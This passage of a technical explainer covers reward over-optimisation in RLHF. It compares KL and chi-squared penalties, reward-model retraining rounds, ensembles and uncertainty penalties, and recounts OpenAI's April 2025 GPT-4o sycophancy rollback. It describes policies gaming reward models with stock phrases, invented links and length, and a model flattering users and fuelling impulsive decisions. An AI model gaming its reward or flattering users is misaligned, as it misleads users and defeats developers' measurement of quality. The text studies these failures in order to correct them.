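KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so rare but extreme changes add little to it. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

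$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

In the table above, χ² is about 100,000 in the first row and about a billion in the last. It grows as the exploit becomes more extreme, while KL divergence shrinks.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used it to prove a lower bound on true improvement. Let *c* be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the initial policy's responses. If both gains are in standard deviations under the initial policy, then

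$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With *c* = 0.8, χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the true gain must be at least 0.38. This bound requires no assumption about the tails or independence. The correlation has to hold only for the initial policy's responses, where developers can most easily measure it.

The bound stops being useful after a very small move, though. The proxy gain equals $\rho\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy reward and the changes in probability. The bound is therefore positive only if

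$$\rho^2 + c^2 > 1$$

For *c* = 0.8, ρ must exceed 0.6. Since χ² is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, its square root is at least 4.4 at 3 nats. If the proxy rewards are normally distributed, the largest possible gain at 3 nats is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, so ρ can't exceed 0.56 and the guarantee no longer applies, even for a perfect training algorithm. OpenAI's final 1.3B summarization policy was at 18 nats, and people still liked its summaries, so the bound is much too cautious for deciding when to stop training.

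The penalty can still work better than the bound suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models with each type of penalty and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. These are the median scores over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
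| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so its clearer benefit is more consistent results. Both penalties did far better than no penalty, but the comparison is between finished runs, and an early checkpoint of the unpenalised policy might have scored well too.

The same paper shows that a penalty on actions can fail in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the initial policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy reached worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a single chatbot reply, but they can differ when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

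Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached chi-squared divergence by a different route, through the amount of preference data. They changed one line of direct preference optimisation so that the penalty combines chi-squared and KL divergence. With *n* comparisons, their method's shortfall against any chosen policy π\* is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

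The data therefore has to cover one good policy well. Under standard direct preference optimisation, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, which may be an undesirable one.

The difference comes from how much each penalty lets a single response's probability grow. If rewards range over *R* points, a KL penalty allows an increase by a factor of roughly $e^{R/\beta}$, while the combined penalty allows roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are about 485 million and 21. However, the guarantee has a large constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

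### Two restraints at once

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats PPO's own restraint on each update as a second KL penalty, so that training has one penalty towards the initial policy and another towards the latest one. If their strengths are β and λ, the ideal next policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;\pi_t^{\,\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}\;e^{r/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

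where $\pi_t$ is the latest policy. With β = 0.02 and λ = 0.18, each update has a weight of 10% on the initial policy and 90% on the latest one. The two penalties conflict once the policy has moved too far, because the first favours going back and the second favours staying put.

Repeating this update eventually leads to the same policy whatever the value of λ, because each update covers a fraction β/(β+λ) of the remaining distance in log-probability. In the example, ten updates cover about 65% of the initial distance. The second penalty therefore only slows training, and in a run of fixed length it has much the same effect as stopping early. Real PPO does not follow this update exactly, and Gao and colleagues found that its built-in restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

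*ARMOR* (2026) also examines which policy to measure the distance from. When over-optimisation begins, it switches the reference from the initial policy to the best policy so far. At a coefficient of 1.0, the penalty kept training stable only by holding the policy so close to the reference that it couldn't improve.

*ARMOR* describes a different problem with weak penalties. The usual KL penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but it doesn't discourage dropping responses that the reference policy gives often. The policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts that the reference policy already used. For example, if 5% of the initial policy's replies contain "you are valued" and training raises this to 100%, the KL divergence can be as little as log 20, or about 3 nats. At InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is then 0.06 points, much less than the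 0.41 points that such a phrase added in the earlier example.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) argues that KL divergence doesn't make training robust enough and analyses a wider family of penalties that includes chi-squared. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) call the worst-case guarantee from *Correlated Proxies* weak and train the policy against the least favourable true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with *c* = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.38 to 0.41. But the new bound is positive under the same condition, ρ² + *c*² > 1, so the policy can't move any further before it loses the guarantee.

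Some developers now train without a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large reasoning runs that succeeded without one, including a PPO run with rule-based rewards. Such rewards can be much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so these runs are weak evidence that chatbots can be trained without the penalty. The same paper describes KL control as a last resort, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward.

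## Renewing the reward model: fresh comparisons, larger models and ensembles

A developer can let the policy change instead of restraining it with a KL penalty, then correct the reward model by training it on comparisons of the policy's latest replies.

In the earlier example, a policy apologises in every sentence of a customer-service letter. If a developer shows labellers these letters beside ordinary ones, and the labellers prefer the ordinary letter 90% of the time, a reward model retrained on these choices will score the ordinary letter about 2.2 points higher. PPO will then no longer push the next policy towards constant apology.

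### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In the helpful-and-harmless project, Bai and colleagues believed that their reward models became unreliable at high scores because they had seen too few good replies. Their remedy, which they called iterated online RLHF, had five steps:

1. Train the best policy possible and deploy it to the crowdworkers.
2. Collect the crowdworkers' comparisons of its replies.
3. Add these to all the earlier comparisons and train new reward models on the whole set.
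4. Train a new policy against a new reward model, starting again from the initial policy.
5. Deploy the new policy and repeat.

Each round took roughly a week. Over about five weeks the team collected 22,000 comparisons this way, all on helpfulness, so the new data could not correct the harmlessness scores.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied, which limits what the reward model can learn from new comparisons. If 90% of a policy's replies contain some habit, only 18% of random pairs will contain one reply with the habit and one without it, and the reward model can learn whether the habit is good only from those pairs. If one reply in each pair comes instead from an earlier policy that has the habit half the time, the share of such pairs rises to 50%.

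Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training, which also let them compare the snapshots. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) still criticises the usual loop as inefficient, because the loop relies on the policy's own randomness to produce anything new.

### The controlled test

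Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two 52B policies for helpfulness only, with identical settings. They trained one policy's reward model on the paper's base data, about 44,000 comparisons of replies from Anthropic's first assistant. They trained the other policy's reward model on an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons each from the base data, best-of-N replies and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

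This is good evidence that comparisons of better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons of ordinary ones. It doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-N sampling, which supplied a third of the mixture and requires no reinforcement learning. Each run also took some of its training prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed. Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better replies.

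The rounds also did not eliminate the reward model's overconfidence. The comparison described earlier used the final policies from this procedure, and their Elo gains fell well short of the reward model's predictions.

The final reward model's accuracy fell as the replies improved, from 74% on the base comparisons to 67% on replies from the weekly rounds. Smaller differences between good replies could explain the whole drop. If the reward model were perfectly calibrated and every pair within each set had the same score gap, 74% accuracy would correspond to a gap of 1.05 points and 67% to a gap of 0.71.

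Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the replies were improving, and expected the weekly rounds to outperform best-of-N sampling in the long run.

### What new comparisons can't repair

Fresh comparisons correct a reward model that has misjudged what labellers want. They don't help if the labellers consistently want the wrong thing.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement was random, and a reward model can average out random mistakes. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on crowdworkers' judgements.

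Collecting more labels doesn't remove a preference that labellers consistently show. If they choose a reply with an invented web link over the same reply without one 65% of the time, the reward model will learn to add about 0.62 points for the link. A hundred times as many labels would only make that estimate more precise. Anthropic's red-teaming labels, which favoured flat refusals, had the same problem. The developer has to change the instructions or the labellers before collecting more labels.

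### Over-optimisation across repeated rounds

Wolf and colleagues studied the loop over four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, they used the gold model to label pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy on the labels, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty.

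In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even beyond that distance for policies that had restarted from the initial policy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed, though every method still showed some over-optimisation.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds, as Anthropic had done, worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from every round, gave lower gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round the combined set was four times as large, so its advantage may come from quantity as much as from variety.

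The starting point mattered even more for policies that had already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. A developer should keep the initial policy and return to it after each round, because a better reward model may not repair an over-optimised policy.

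A similar risk arises in repeated direct preference optimisation, where each round's policy usually becomes the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that errors learned from noisy labels then carry over into the next round's objective and can grow. Any constraint that keeps the new policy close to its reference also keeps it close to a policy with those errors.

These experiments used small models. For larger ones, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes retraining the reward model at every iteration as requiring too much computation. It instead adds a small component that adjusts the reward model's scores using the policy's internal states. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model by self-supervision while the policy trains, but this supplies no new human judgements, so it can't reveal that people have come to dislike a new behaviour in the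 policy's outputs.

### Larger reward models and ensembles

Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models allow more optimisation before quality falls, but a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model. Coste and colleagues instead trained several copies of a small reward model. This ensemble needs only extra fine-tuning.

Each of their ensembles had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The invented scores below show how the results differ, with half the variance subtracted in the last column.

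| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Overrated by one member | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Overrated by all five | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Averaging the ensemble members' scores places the reply that one member overrates above the sound reply, while the other two methods don't. None of the three methods catches the error in the last row.

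In Coste and colleagues' gold-model experiments with flipped labels, optimising the ensemble's average score under best-of-N sampling still led to over-optimisation, but the other two ensemble methods showed none. All three ended with gold scores up to about 75% higher than single reward models reached on average, or about 30% higher without flipped labels. Part of that gain comes from measuring at the end of the run, when the gold scores for single reward models had already passed their peak, so a developer using a single model would have lost less by stopping earlier.

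Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance between its scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Ensembles of four or five reward models were enough, and their benefit added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. Wolf and colleagues found that at 70 million parameters, combining the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, but at 160 million, taking the average or lowest score came close to the results of retraining on all the data.

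The results might be worse with human labellers, whose mistakes often follow patterns that all five members can learn, than with randomly flipped labels, which have no such pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that members from separate pretraining runs worked better than members that differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained members could share an error, such as the preference for lists described earlier. In 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the members' independent errors cancel and the policy converges on the one that is best for their average score, including any bias they share.

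### Penalising uncertain scores

Running several reward models during PPO takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated uncertainty from a single reward model. Its last layer turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, *e*, and multiplies these by learned weights to get the score. The uncertainty is

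$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the reward model's training data, λ is a small constant and *b* sets the overall scale. *U* is large for responses unlike those in the training data.

For example, suppose *e* has only two numbers, one for ordinary prose and one for lists. The training data contains 99 pure-prose responses, each represented as (1, 0), and three pure lists, each (0, 1). With λ = 1, *M* has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is then 0.1*b* for prose and 0.5*b* for a list, five times as much.

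Subtracting this uncertainty from each reply's score is too cautious, because it assumes the worst about every reply separately. The reward model has one set of weights, and one set can't overrate every reply by the maximum amount. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, instead finds the single plausible set of weights that gives the policy's replies the lowest average score relative to reference responses, such as good answers written by people.

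GPT-4 and human labellers judged the resulting 7B policies against each other on Anthropic's assistant data and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Some of the comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Assistant replies, wins and losses | Summaries, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% and 20% | 75% and 18% |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% and 25% | 55% and 39% |
| PPO with an ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43% and 30.5% | 77% and 20% |

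On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses. Much of the improvement there probably comes from these good examples rather than from how AdvPO handles uncertainty. Based on the last row, one 7B reward model with an uncertainty estimate seems to be a better use of memory than three 3B ones.

The formula measures only how familiar a reply is. If labellers have often rewarded invented links, a reply with an invented link will look familiar, so the formula will apply only a small penalty to its undeserved score.

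### More robust reward-model training

Another approach changes how the reward model learns from existing comparisons. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observed that the pairwise loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. This stretches the reward model's internal representations, which they argue makes its scores unreliable on unfamiliar replies. They added a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by a small weight.

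The clearest effect was on length. The table shows results for a 1.5B policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with a baseline model's and corrects for length.

| Policy | Average response length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

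Responses became about 39% shorter than with the ordinary reward model. The win rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, which is weak evidence of better answers. The paper's abstract reports this as a 7% gain, which is a relative figure.

On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the reward model's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 47.8% to 52.1%, while its accuracy on easy ones fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on the hard comparisons predicts a trained policy's quality much better.

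It is also unclear why the penalty works. It was meant to restrain extreme scores, but a batch containing only scores of +10 and −10 would incur no penalty, because they average to zero. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on reward models that handle images as well as text, and its default recipe omits it.

*reWordBench* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that a reward model's score can change when the input is merely reworded. Training the reward model to score paraphrases alike also made it more consistent under other kinds of rewording, and a language-model judge preferred outputs produced using this reward model. Robust training, like an ensemble, still depends on what the comparisons cover. The improvement didn't extend to safety questions, presumably because the training data contained none labelled as such.

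### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

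The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

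This looks mainly like label mismatch. If the policy had been exploiting errors in predicted user ratings, users should have liked it less than the reward implied. Instead, the users whose ratings supplied the reward apparently approved of the result, while OpenAI, judging by its own published standards for the model, did not. OpenAI's first statement, quoted on a software blog (Willison, 2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply at the time, which can differ from whether the reply served them well.

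Exploitation may have contributed. Users may have preferred agreeable replies only slightly, and reinforcement learning may have exaggerated that preference, as it did with the length of summaries. Users' ratings at successive points in training would help to separate the two causes, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

Either way, collecting more thumbs-up data would have been a poor remedy, because users who reward flattery would have rewarded it again. OpenAI restored the previous version, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases based on expert judgement even when user tests look good.

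### From symptom to correction

A developer who sees several of these symptoms should deal with label mismatch first, because every retrained reward model will learn from the same labels.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model predicts new comparisons poorly before any policy training | Overfitting | Collect more comparisons, or make fewer passes over the existing ones |
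| The score keeps rising while labellers' preference for the policy levels off or falls | Exploitation | Return to the best checkpoint, then retrain the reward model on comparisons of the late replies and restart from the initial policy |
| A second reward model's score levels off while the training score rises | Probably exploitation | Have people compare the checkpoints before training further |
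| A stock phrase spreads through the replies, and the initial policy rarely used it | Exploitation, or labels that favour the phrase | Find out whether labellers prefer replies with the phrase, then correct the reward model or the labels |
| Labellers like the policy as much as the score predicts, but experts object | Label mismatch | Write new instructions and collect new labels |
| Benchmark scores fall while labellers' ratings hold steady | Lost skills outside the training prompts | Mix pretraining data into the policy's training |
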